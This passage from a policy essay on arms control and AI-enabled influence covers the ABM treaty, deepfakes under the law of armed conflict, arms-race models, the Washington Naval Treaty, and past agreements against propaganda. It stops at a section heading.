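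Officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the treaty to promote stability. If neither side could block retaliation, neither would be tempted to strike first, and neither would need more missiles to overcome the other's defences.

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. They thought American electronics and computing would produce a much better defence than anything the Soviets could build, and proposed Safeguard, a system with 12 sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50-50 over its first phase, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, so they backed a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. When Congress later seemed more willing to pay, they pressed for four American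 sites for every Soviet one. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers.

The treaty of May 1972 banned nationwide missile defences. It allowed each side two sites, which a later amendment cut to one. It restricted tests and radars, and banned testing or deploying new kinds of defence but allowed research on them. Either party could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Laird's camp wanted research and the right to withdraw because it saw the treaty as a pause during which American technology could improve, while supporters of stability regarded the limits as permanent.

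In the 1980s advocates of disarmament began to support the treaty for a third reason. They argued that both countries could make deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals as long as both remained open to attack, because a government facing no defences needs fewer missiles to be sure of retaliating.

In the 1990s the treaty lost the supporters who had wanted an advantage. Many thought the technology was finally ready, and the small missile forces of countries such as North Korea gave them a new reason to use it. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and it did in 2002. Supporters of stability saw this as a betrayal of the treaty's principles.

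Under the treaty, the two governments left most of their own people undefended for 30 years. It is hard to say whether this made anyone safer, because the superpowers fought no nuclear war either before the treaty or while it was in force.

### The damage that influence does in wartime

Wartime influence kills people indirectly, through what they do after they believe a message. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore usually focuses on whether a story endangers people's lives, safety or dignity rather than on whether it is true, as its *Harmful information* explains. A false alert can send civilians away from shelter, and a rumour about aid workers can keep the sick from seeking treatment.

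If the fake accounts that urged Iranians to go to Evin Prison in June 2025 had drawn a crowd, they could have led civilians into an air strike.

Influence can also incite atrocities, and Morrow's findings suggest how AI could make this worse. Armies respond quickly to violations, but they act on what they believe the enemy has done, so a convincing forgery of soldiers murdering prisoners could lead to real murders within days. Even if the fake were exposed a week later, the real murders would give the other side a reason to retaliate.

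The harm from false orders to surrender is more complicated. If Ukrainian soldiers had obeyed the fake video of President Zelensky in March 2022, fewer of them might have died in battle, though Ukraine might have lost the war. A failed fake can also do harm, because soldiers who learn from it to doubt orders to stop fighting may ignore a real one.

To end a war, leaders need their soldiers to believe that an order to stop fighting is real. At noon on 15 August 1945, Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender by radio. Morrow recounts that a group of officers at Fukuoka listened to the broadcast, then took 17 captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. The war still ended, because most Japanese forces accepted that the emperor had spoken and obeyed him. AI can now imitate a leader's voice, so an officer who wants to keep fighting can more plausibly dismiss a genuine broadcast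 as fake.

Two leaders who both want a ceasefire may also fail to get one if neither trusts the other's messages. Even if they trust each other's messages, each may face a public that believes its side is winning, or that the enemy has just committed a massacre. In May 2025, the false reports that India had captured Islamabad could have made any ceasefire look like giving up gains, but India and Pakistan still agreed to one over their military hotline. A private channel that both sides trusted seems to have mattered more than the quality of public information, at least in a war of a few days. A longer war would give false stories more time to harden public opinion.

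### What the law of armed conflict allows

The law of armed conflict allows many tricks that mislead an enemy, known as ruses. Perfidy means gaining the enemy's trust by falsely claiming the law's protection, intending to betray that trust. Article 37 of the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. It also lists misinformation among the permitted ruses, provided it breaks no other rule.

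*Foghorns of war* (Rodenhäuser and D’Cunha, 2023) sets out the other rules that apply to information. The table combines these rules with two examples, on forged orders and faked surrenders, from the Lieber Institute's *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict*.

| Message | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A forged order that moves enemy troops or supplies | Lawful ruse | Armies may deceive each other |
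| A faked surrender that lures soldiers into an ambush | Unlawful perfidy | It exploits the enemy's duty to spare people who surrender |
| A false air-raid alarm meant to terrorise civilians or drive them out | Probably unlawful | The law forbids threats of violence made mainly to spread terror among civilians |
| A call to kill civilians or prisoners | Unlawful | A party to a war must not encourage violations |
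| A threat to take no prisoners | Unlawful | The law forbids the threat as well as the act |
| An appeal to civilians to oppose their government | Lawful | The law does not protect political loyalty |
| A genuine video of a prisoner of war | Often unlawful | It exposes the prisoner to public curiosity |

The United States and Israel have not joined the 1977 protocol. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* notes that they dispute how much harm the ban on perfidy covers.

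The Zelensky video most resembles the forged order in the first row. The video was probably lawful if the side behind it was prepared to treat soldiers who obeyed it as prisoners. Shooting them after they laid down their arms would have been a crime with or without the video.

Some writers think that AI has exposed a gap in the law. *Digital Deception in Warfare*, from IPRI, a research institute in Islamabad, criticizes existing law for not explicitly regulating deception by AI. Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars* notes that a fake video made in wartime falls under the same rules as older tricks, but says those rules may not be adequate for information warfare. The rules forbid a faked surrender because soldiers who had seen one would stop accepting real ones. An important gap is that they do not forbid forging an order from an enemy's headquarters, although enough forged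 orders could make troops distrust a genuine order to cease fire.

The Red Cross has recently paid more attention to information, but has not proposed a new rule against false information in general. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) lists six priorities for governments on digital threats, and false information is not among them. One priority is the use of AI in cyber operations, where the ICRC asks whether existing law is enough or states need additional limits. A draft resolution of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2026) would make harmful information a key item at the Movement's next international conference, which governments also attend.

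The ICRC's working paper also describes a sharp rise in civilian hackers, with dozens of groups joining wars between states since 2022. Morrow found that restraint works worst under this condition. If thousands of volunteers can make a fake, a government can't easily tell whether its enemy ordered it, and may retaliate for a fake that the enemy had tried to prevent.

### Persuading soldiers to surrender

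Some wartime influence saves lives. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition dropped millions of leaflets with instructions for surrendering to Iraqi soldiers. Tens of thousands of the soldiers gave themselves up, many of them carrying the leaflets. The leaflets weren't the only cause, since the soldiers had also endured weeks of bombing, but soldiers who want to surrender need to know how to do it without being shot.

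A chatbot could encourage surrender better than a leaflet by telling a soldier in his own language which road to take, what to do with his rifle and how his captors will treat him. It would probably work best on soldiers who already wanted to stop fighting. In the petition experiments, AI gained most of its extra signatures from people who already supported the cause. Outside observers found no significant defections resulting from Israel's appeals to Iranian soldiers and officers in 2025 and 2026.

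These appeals depend on captors keeping their promise and on soldiers being willing to accept a surrender. Morrow's model of the battlefield helps explain when soldiers will accept one. A soldier who spares an enemy risks being tricked. Suppose, for illustration, that he counts being tricked as a loss of 5, shooting a man who was honestly surrendering as a loss of 2, and a fight in which both shoot as a loss of 1. If p is the chance of a trick, his average loss is 5p if he spares the enemy and p + 2(1 − p) if he shoots, so he shoots if p is above one-third. A few faked surrenders could push his estimate of p above that level, and he would then shoot men who honestly wanted to give up.

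A complete ban on AI-enabled influence in wartime would lead to more deaths, because it would forbid honest appeals to surrender and warnings to civilians to leave a town before an attack. A ban on false messages alone would do less harm, but a lie can sometimes save lives too, for instance by convincing a garrison that its government has already surrendered.

Unless AI proves far more effective at the front than it has so far, the lives that honest surrender appeals save matter more than the wars they might encourage. The best argument for banning such appeals as well is that a government that expected the enemy's army to surrender or desert would have more reason to invade, just as one with good missile defences would have more reason to strike first. But armies already receive these appeals by leaflet and loudspeaker, and those that believe in their cause mostly ignore them.

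However persuasive AI becomes, both sides in a war need to be able to surrender, stop fighting and move civilians out of danger. Faked surrenders, ceasefires and safety warnings make real ones harder to believe, so each side has a reason to avoid them, even while it deceives the other about almost everything else.

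## Arms racing and the cost of preparing for war

The third purpose of arms control is to reduce the expense and political strain of preparing for war. Taxpayers pay for nuclear missiles even when the missiles are never launched. Each new weapons programme also makes the other side question its purpose, and strengthens those in both countries who want a harder line.

Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to answer the other's weapons with more or newer ones. It is a matter of degree. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson modeled arms races with equations in which each side's spending responds to the other's. In a simplified version, one state spends an extra 100, and each side then answers the other's increase with one half as large. The increases are 100, 50, 25 and so on, for a total of 200. If each side answers with nine-tenths as much, the total is 1,000.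 If each side fully matches the other's increases, the total grows without limit.

Governments can weaken a rival's response by avoiding weapons that provoke it. A missile defence gives the rival a reason to build more missiles to get through it, while a submarine that is merely hard to find does not. Richardson's equations also had terms for the burden of military spending, which slows a race, and for grievances, which make a state arm regardless of what its rival spends.

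### Why both sides arm

In the table below, weapons cost 10, a lead over the other side is worth 15, and falling behind is a loss of 20. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −20, B gets 5 |
| A arms | A gets 5, B gets −20 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

Whatever B does, A does better by arming. A gets 5 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −10 instead of −20 if B arms. B is in the same position, so both arm and both lose 10, when each would have got 0 if neither had armed. This can happen even if neither side is aggressive or mistaken.

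An agreement can help if a cheat expects the other side to find out and respond. If detection and response take a year, the cheat gains 5 and then loses 10 in every year of the race that follows. If they take five years, the cheat gains 25 first and may hope to have won a lasting advantage by then.

The table is wrong about a state that wants superiority. Such a state might value equal restraint at −15, because equality would end its plans. It would then prefer a race, at −10, and no equal limit could satisfy it. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* says Hitler hoped that Britain and France would stand still while Germany raced ahead, and that he meant to use the lead for wars of expansion. A defender may want superiority too. Jervis thought arms control pointless or even dangerous if either side believed that only a superior ability to destroy the enemy's weapons would deter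 war.

The table also rests on the assumption that weapons are pure waste when both sides have them. Suppose instead that two unarmed states would run a 5 per cent risk of a war that would reduce each state's payoff by 400, and that arming removes the risk. Mutual restraint then has an expected payoff of −20 for each state, so a race, at −10, is the better outcome.

There is some evidence that arming deters. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, compared spending and armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years. A 12 per cent rise in a country's military spending, about the average yearly change, did not make conflict more likely in the short run. Ten years later, conflict was about 2 per cent less likely than average. It was 3.6 per cent less likely in democracies but 0.8 per cent more likely in autocracies.

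However, most of this effect came from civil wars, and Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect on direct conflict between pairs of states. Their results are evidence against the idea that every build-up makes war more likely, but only weak evidence that an arms race between two rivals prevents war. Formal models are also inconclusive. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986) compared several and found that their results depended heavily on their assumptions, though mutual cuts to moderate levels did not make war more likely in the alternatives it examined.

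Some strategists doubt that rivals respond to each other as closely as the table implies. An essay that the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) republished from its archive argues that arms race theorists focus far too much on interaction between the two sides. If a state builds weapons mainly because its navy wants them or its factories need the work, a rival's promise of restraint will save it little money.

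### Brodie's case for saving money

Bernard Brodie argued in 1976 that saving money should be the main aim of arms control. He wanted objectives that were consistent with one another, worth achieving and at least partly achievable, and he thought the other two purposes, making war less likely and making it less destructive, were not achievable enough. The probability of war between the superpowers was already "extremely low", in his view, and arms control could do little to change it. Only very small arsenals would make a nuclear war much less destructive, and neither side was willing to accept those. His best example of saving money was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which spared both countries the expense of defences that did not work well.

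Krepon replied on Arms Control Wonk that, apart from that treaty, the savings were "fanciful". Presidents often had to promise new weapons to persuade the Senate to approve an agreement, and both sides spent money exploiting loopholes or guarding against them. Spending fell after the Soviet Union broke up, but the United States later planned to replace its missiles, submarines and bombers at a cost of more than a trillion dollars. Krepon added that savings would be worthless if the result was nuclear war.

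This last point answers Brodie only if arms control affects the chance of war, which he denied. But even a small effect would be enough. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, lowering its yearly probability from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 would save an expected 10,000 lives a year. Brodie's argument requires the effect to be almost exactly zero, and he could not have known that it was. Jervis thought Brodie's view had considerable merit, but noted that arms control may have helped produce the stability that made war seem so unlikely in 1976.

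### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty meant partly "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". It dealt mainly with capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), the strategic weapons of the time. The limits below come from the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924).

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
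|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few listed exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years.

All three governments wanted to spend less. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, admitted privately that his country had no chance of building the fleet he had planned. Costlow (2022) therefore argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that the treaty mostly ratified decisions governments had already made.

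The treaty may have saved more than that suggests. Costlow also quotes Japanese naval officials who wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but settled for 60 because they expected a much more intense building race if the conference failed. As in the payoff table, each government wanted to stop, but stopping was safer if the others did too.

Japan began to cut its naval spending before the treaty was in force, relying on an American promise. In November 1922, nine months before the governments exchanged ratifications, it announced a cut of 117 million yen, or about 30 per cent, which brought its naval budget down to 276 million. The Taranaki Daily News (1922) reported that the cut followed an American assurance that the US naval budget would respect the spirit of the conference.

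The three countries gave up many ships, including some that were only planned. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) puts the total at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. But the treaty let each country build as many smaller warships as it liked, up to 10,000 tons each with 8-inch guns. Japan built fast, heavily armed cruisers as substitutes for battleships, and competition in submarines continued. Krepon therefore calls the ten-year pause in battleship building "a fiction." That goes too far, because the pause did stop most battleships, and a 10,000-ton cruiser is a much smaller purchase than a 35,000-ton battleship.

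The treaty did less to ease political strain. On the day Japan accepted the lower ratio, a senior naval officer, Katō Kanji, wept and shouted that war with America had begun. Japan's defence policy came to describe such a war as inevitable, at a time when neither navy could attack the other across the Pacific. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Costlow thinks the treaty also weakened deterrence, because Congress did not want to pay for ships that the next agreement might abolish. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to a later naval conference, blamed Congress, the president and the public instead. The treaties allowed more ships than the United States built, and under its 1936 plans the navy would not have reached the permitted strength until 1942. Japan did not respond to American restraint by holding back. The United States then rearmed, and in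 September 1941 Japanese leaders calculated that the American navy would overtake theirs after the following autumn, which gave them a motive for preventive war.

### Whether arms races lead to war

To test whether arms races lead to war, political scientists have compared how often disputes between states ended in war among those that followed an arms race and those that did not.

Wallace (*Arms Races and Escalation*, 1979) found a very strong link between arms races and escalation in 99 serious disputes between major powers. Diehl (*Arms Races and Escalation*, 1983) tried to replicate the result and could not. Sample (*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, 1997) found a link with every measure and list of disputes that earlier scholars had used. Miller (2025) repeated the comparison with newer data on strategic rivals.

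| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The counts for Diehl are the ones that fit his published percentages; Miller reproduces slightly different ones.

Wallace's figures are so high partly because he split each world war into pairs of countries, so a single war supplied many of his cases. His measure of an arms race multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth, and critics pointed out that a very fast build-up by one side alone could produce a high score. He also never published the measure in a form that others could check.

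Diehl corrected for these problems and concluded that there was no relationship between arms races and war. But with only 12 arms races, he could have detected only a very large one. Sample found a rate of war after an arms race of 26 per cent, almost the same as Diehl's. But she had three times as many disputes and a lower rate of war among those without an arms race, so the difference between the two groups was too large to put down to chance. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference to her results.

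Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, questioned whether a pattern found among major powers would hold for smaller states. Miller's data include many smaller states and show a similar gap. Some later findings suggest that nuclear weapons weaken the link.

States arm against rivals they already expect to fight, so hostility may explain both the arms race and the war, and a link between them does not show that the race caused the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, complained that scholars had spent two decades on whether the two were associated, and called for tests of whether the connection was direct, indirect or spurious. The link remains in tests that control for the issue in dispute, past disputes and the balance of power, which makes it less likely that hostility alone explains it.

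Even if arms races caused the whole difference, preventing them would not prevent most wars. In Miller's data, 95 disputes at the ordinary rate of 8 per cent would have produced about 8 wars instead of 20, which is 12 fewer out of 200. In Sample's data, there would have been about 10 fewer out of 31, a much larger share because she studied major powers.

### What an agreement on influence would save

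An agreement to limit AI-enabled influence would save the attacker little money, because a persuasive conversation costs about 5 cents in computing and much of the technology comes from companies that built it for other customers.

Defence is more expensive than attack. Suppose somebody sends a ministry 1,000 plausible false messages at 5 cents each, or $50 in all. If officials who earn $50 an hour need ten minutes to check each message, the ministry spends about $8,300, so the attacker can afford to continue for much longer.

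Some of the greatest harm from defending against influence operations does not appear in a budget. Officials who have learned to suspect forgery will hesitate over genuine messages. Open debate can also suffer, because a government that looks for foreign voices in domestic arguments may start to treat its critics as foreign agents. Defensive work can also set off political disputes, which do harm whichever side is right. In April 2025, for example, the US State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the office had cost more than $50 million a year and accused it of censoring Americans, which its defenders denied.

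An agreement between two governments would not remove most of these costs. Criminals also imitate people's voices, as in the Arup fraud, so a ministry would still have to check its calls. Third countries and domestic groups could still run false accounts. The agreement would most likely reduce political strain, since two governments that stopped interfering in each other's politics would have one less grievance, provided each believed that the other had stopped.

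### "Cognitive warfare"

Military writers increasingly use the term "cognitive warfare" for efforts to change how people perceive events, make decisions and act. NATO has studied it since 2018, and its chief scientist published a report on it in 2025. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, an article for the US National Defense University, Giordano (2026) urges the alliance to turn the idea into working capabilities. Giordano, who worked on the early studies, wants permanent teams to watch for signs of an attack, training to protect soldiers' judgement, and military doctrine that plans for effects on the mind alongside cyber and electronic warfare.

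These are recommendations, and Giordano gives no budget for them. Other evidence of programmes is uneven, and the GoLaxy leak is still the most detailed. Chinese military writers call much the same activity "cognitive domain operations".

Each side cites the other's activity as its reason to build. Giordano bases his case on what adversaries can do, and GoLaxy justified its system in the same way. This fits a security dilemma, but people who want funding also make this argument when no rival has done anything new. Giordano asks NATO to find out which countries have these capabilities and what programmes they run, so his call to build is partly a response to a threat that nobody has yet measured.

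Other evidence does not fit a pattern of action and reaction well. According to Kerr's *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*, Russia, China and Iran developed their online influence skills by controlling information at home. They would have had reason to do that whatever NATO did. The United States closed its State Department office while warnings about foreign influence were increasing. Wallace and his critics could at least compare yearly military spending, but spending on influence is mostly secret or included in larger budgets. The claim that a cognitive arms race is under way is therefore plausible but unproven.

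Such a race could still develop, because defensive and offensive work can look alike. Teaching the public to recognise fakes threatens nobody, but a team that maps how rumours spread through a foreign population can use the map to detect an attack or to plan one. Giordano recommends AI for both purposes. A rival that learns of the team cannot easily tell which purpose it serves, and may set up a team of its own.

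### The campaign against the neutron bomb

Influence can also change what a rival builds. In the late 1970s the United States planned to deploy the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills more by radiation and less by blast than an ordinary one of similar size. NATO wanted it for use against Soviet tank crews in Europe. According to Kerr, the Soviet Union responded with a massive covert propaganda campaign, using newspapers and front organisations to turn European and American opinion against the weapon and encourage protests that would divide NATO.

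President Carter put off production of the neutron bomb in April 1978. The Soviet Union got what it wanted without giving up a weapon of its own, though its campaign against the bomb may not have been the reason. Many Europeans disliked, without Soviet prompting, a bomb that killed people but spared buildings. Carter had his own doubts, and West Germany would not accept the weapon unless another country on the continent did too. The delay lasted only until 1981, when President Reagan ordered production.

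If a government thinks propaganda can stop a rival's weapon, it has less reason to offer a concession in exchange. Influence is therefore an alternative to arms control as well as a possible subject for it.

Influence can also backfire. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that the Soviet Union was turning out long-range missiles like sausages. His boasts helped persuade many Americans that there was a "missile gap", and the United States built missiles much faster than it might otherwise have done and took the lead. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

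Kerr notes that only great powers could run a covert campaign as large as the one against the neutron bomb during the Cold War, and that a third country might now try to wreck an agreement between two others. The US Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators can block one. An outsider who wanted an arms race to continue would need to persuade only the voters or advisers that a few undecided senators listen to.

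## Past agreements and proposals to restrain propaganda and interference

Governments negotiated limits on propaganda decades before arms control theory existed. They have promised not to stir up unrest among each other's citizens, not to incite war by radio, and to correct false stories in the press. None of these promises mentions AI, but they are the best evidence of which promises rival states will make and which they will keep.

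### The Roosevelt-Litvinov letters of 1933

The United States did not recognise the Soviet government for 16 years after the revolution of 1917. One reason was the Communist International, or Comintern, an organisation based in Moscow that directed communist parties in other countries. On 16 November 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt and the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, opened diplomatic relations by exchanging letters.

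*Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (1933) contains four Soviet pledges. In the broadest, the Soviet government promised to refrain "from any act overt or covert" that might harm the order or security of the United States, and to restrain every organisation it controlled or paid. It also promised not to allow any group on its territory that aimed to overthrow the American political order, a description that fitted the Comintern, though the pledge did not name it. Roosevelt promised the same, but only within the limits of the Constitution and American law.

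The letters on non-interference included no way to check compliance, but the first serious breach was easy to see. In the summer of 1935 the Comintern held a world congress in Moscow, where American communists reported on their work at home. The United States protested. The Soviet government did not dispute what had happened, but denied responsibility for it, replying that it had accepted no obligations concerning the Comintern.

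In 1948 Moscow endorsed Henry Wallace, a US presidential candidate who wanted warmer relations with the Soviet Union. Saradzhyan (2020) writes in *US-Russian Non-Interference Pact* that the letters arguably brought some respite from interference before then. Any respite was short, because the congress met less than two years after Litvinov signed. The letters eased political strain by removing an obstacle to diplomatic relations, but the promise of non-interference mattered more as a condition for recognition than as a limit on Moscow's conduct.

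### The broadcasting convention of 1936

The League of Nations, the international body founded after the First World War, tried to write general rules on propaganda. *The League of Nations and the Mass Media* (1986) places this work alongside the "moral disarmament" that delegates discussed at the disarmament conference of 1932–33. The idea was that cuts in weapons would not last unless governments also addressed the hostility that newspapers, films and broadcasts spread.

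The outcome for radio was the League's *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937), which governments signed in Geneva in September 1936. It imposed four main duties:

- Article 1 required governments to stop broadcasts that incited people in any territory to acts against another member's internal order or security.
- Article 2 required them to ensure that stations on their territory did not incite war against another member, or acts likely to lead to war.
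- Article 3 required them to stop harmful statements that the broadcaster knew, or ought to have known, were false, and to have errors corrected as soon as possible.
- Article 4 required them to ensure, "especially in time of crisis", that stations checked their news about international relations before broadcasting it.

Articles 2 and 4 are directly intended to make war less likely. Article 4 would also have made foreign radio less likely to confirm a false alarm.

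The convention provided for no inspectors, but they were hardly necessary because anyone with a receiver could hear a foreign broadcast. Members that could not settle a dispute by diplomacy were to take it to arbitration or an international court. Each government also had to write the rules into the charters and licences of its broadcasters, so the duties applied to private stations as well as state ones.

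Twenty-eight states signed the convention, but not Germany, Japan or the United States. Italy had been prominent in the discussions but withdrew its delegation shortly before the signing, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). The Soviet Union signed with reservations and did not ratify. Belgium declared that the convention did not affect any right it had to jam improper broadcasts. Spain, two months into its civil war, reserved the right to stop hostile propaganda "by all possible means" if the official procedure was too slow.

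The convention came into force in April 1938, three weeks after Germany annexed Austria, which had signed it. About 20 states had joined by the start of the Second World War. They included Britain, France and the Scandinavian countries, which had little wish to incite wars against each other, but the governments that used radio most aggressively had not joined. This fits well with Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need it least. Grandin (1939), in *The Political Use of the Radio*, judged that broadcasting often served to incite hatred instead of improving understanding.

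The United Nations' official record of the treaty, *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, shows that the Soviet Union ratified it in 1982 and that Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Afghanistan and Mongolia followed later that decade. All of them refused to let another member take them to court without their consent. The Soviet government also reserved the right to "take any measures to preserve its interests", even against actions that did not break the convention.

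Meanwhile the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain left the convention. The Dutch gave notice in October 1982, before the Soviet ratification arrived, so the departures were not simply a reaction to the new members. France said the convention no longer seemed compatible with its 1982 broadcasting law. A government can promise to stop certain broadcasts only if it has the power to stop them, and France was giving up some of that power. The convention is still formally in force, and Russia remains a party.

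### The American-Soviet talks on disinformation

"Active measures" was the Soviet term for using slogans, selected facts and lies to influence foreign publics and governments. One campaign in the 1980s claimed that the United States had created the AIDS virus as a weapon. *The forgotten process*, Cull's (2021) history of what he calls "information disarmament", describes how the Soviet and US governments came to negotiate about such stories.

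In April 1987 the US surgeon general told a visiting Soviet delegation that cooperation on AIDS research would end unless the campaign stopped. Two months later Charles Wick, the director of the US Information Agency, which ran American broadcasting and cultural programmes abroad, met Valentin Falin, the head of a Soviet news agency. Wick walked out when Falin defended a story that the United States had developed an "ethnic bomb" to kill particular races. In a July memorandum headed *Shultz-Shevardnadze Talks/Soviet Disinformation*, Wick (1987) suggested putting Soviet disinformation on the formal agenda for talks between the two countries' foreign ministers.

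A small group of American officials also collected Soviet forgeries and published the evidence. According to a National Defense University study of the group, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev complained to Secretary of State George Shultz about the group's August 1987 report, but Shultz did not back down. Soviet scientists disavowed the AIDS story in the official press that November.

At the Washington summit in December, Gorbachev told Wick there would be "no more lying, no more disinformation". Wick was hopeful but told reporters that it might be "like putting love letters in a hollow log", according to the Los Angeles Times' *USIA Chief Presses Drive on Soviet Disinformation*.

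The first formal round of talks took place in Washington in the first half of 1988. According to a participant's account in the Foreign Service Journal (2023), Wick opened with a list of false stories, and the Soviet officials angrily denied responsibility. Later, a senior Soviet propaganda official admitted that Soviet scientists had long ago rejected the claim about AIDS, and a foreign ministry official conceded that his department had sometimes put out "incorrect information".

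At the second round, in Moscow in September, the negotiators discussed an early-warning system modelled on the hotline. If either embassy spotted a false story, it would alert the other government, which could quickly issue an authoritative correction. The arrangement was modest and involved no treaty. Each side could monitor the other by reading its press, and American embassies around the world were already sending home examples of Soviet forgeries.

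Cull finds that the truce held until the end of 1990. By the end of 1988 the Soviet Union had stopped jamming Radio Liberty, the American-funded station that broadcast to its citizens. At a third round of talks in February 1990, the delegations treated disinformation as a minor problem, and both sides had apparently kept their promise to print corrections. By mid-1991 Soviet intelligence was again spreading stories against the United States, including one about a trade in babies' organs.

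The threat to end research cooperation gave Moscow a practical reason to stop spreading lies, and exposure made the lies embarrassing. But Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West on almost every subject, and the evidence does not show how much the talks added to that. Cull thinks the talks depended on a rough equality between the two countries. As the Soviet Union weakened, one of its diplomats came to see them as closer to surrender than negotiation.

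Some Soviet influence also changed form instead of stopping. The U.S. Information Agency's *Soviet Active Measures in the "Post-Cold War" Era* (1992) found that crude anti-American stories declined markedly after 1988, while slander against domestic opponents such as Boris Yeltsin increased. Soviet officials spread warnings that the break-up of their country would leave aggressive new republics with nuclear weapons.

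The agency counted conciliatory slogans, such as a call for a non-nuclear world, as active measures. It had some incentive to find a continuing threat, because it was writing for the congressional committee that controlled its budget. The nuclear warning also had some basis, since Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan ended up with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. A promise not to lie does not stop a government from spreading a true warning for selfish reasons.

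### The codes of conduct for information security

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary *International code of conduct for information security* to the UN General Assembly. States that subscribed would promise not to use information technology for hostile acts or aggression, and not to spread "information weapons".

States subscribing to the code would also cooperate to curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism. The version on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also covers information that could weaken another country's stability or harm its "spiritual and cultural environment". The code did not provide for inspectors or a court.

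Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the sponsors of a revised version of the code, submitted with the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 January 2015 from the Permanent Representatives* (2015). The sponsors dropped the phrase about information weapons and added a promise not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs. They also narrowed the duty to curb information so that it covered only incitement to terrorism, separatism, extremism and certain kinds of hatred. The General Assembly never adopted either version, and a United Nations group of government experts only "noted" the revised code in 2015.

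The wording reflects a dispute about what needs protecting. Russia and China speak of "information security", which covers the content of messages as well as the computers and cables that carry them. In their view, a government is responsible for order at home, and a foreign message designed to bring down that government is a form of attack. They see no reason to exempt intervention by internet from the General Assembly's 1965 declaration that no state may intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever". They also object that a few countries own the most important technology. The 2011 code would have stopped states from using this advantage to undermine others' control of their own networks. It appeared in the year of the Arab uprisings, when protesters used American social media to organise against their governments.

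The United States and its allies prefer the term "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of networks and data from theft or damage. In their view, an opinion that crosses a border is not an attack, and people have a right to receive information from abroad. A newspaper's report on corruption may well undermine a country's political stability, so a government could use the code of conduct to justify censoring it. The Internet Governance Project, an early critic, objected to the clause on curbing information but not to the promise to avoid hostile acts. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) considers how the revised code might affect human rights law. *Russia's Public Stance on Cyber/Information Warfare* (Giles, 2012) compares Russia's stated principles with its treatment of protesters after its parliamentary elections in December 2011.

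Neither side has been consistent. Britain and France once accepted Article 1 of the broadcasting convention, which is about as broad as the code's clause. The US Information Agency came close to the Russian view in 1992 when it warned that even friendly messages could harm American interests. Russia was defending non-interference at the UN while a company in St Petersburg used false American identities to buy advertisements and stage rallies before the 2016 US election.

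The fear of censorship is still a sound objection to the codes, because the duty to curb information applied to anyone's speech, true or false, whether or not a state was behind it. It is a much weaker objection to a rule against secret government operations.

Existing international law does not settle whether a state may secretly deceive another state's voters. Corn (2020), in *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention*, explains that states generally accept a rule against intervention in matters each may decide for itself, such as its political system. But the International Court of Justice has said that intervention is unlawful only if it involves coercion, and a voter who believes a lie has not obviously been coerced. Corn proposes borrowing from the law of fraud, which treats deception as wrong because it takes away a person's free choice. The rule would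 then cover large-scale secret deception but not open persuasion, though states would still have to agree on how to distinguish the two.

### Influence in the UN cyber talks

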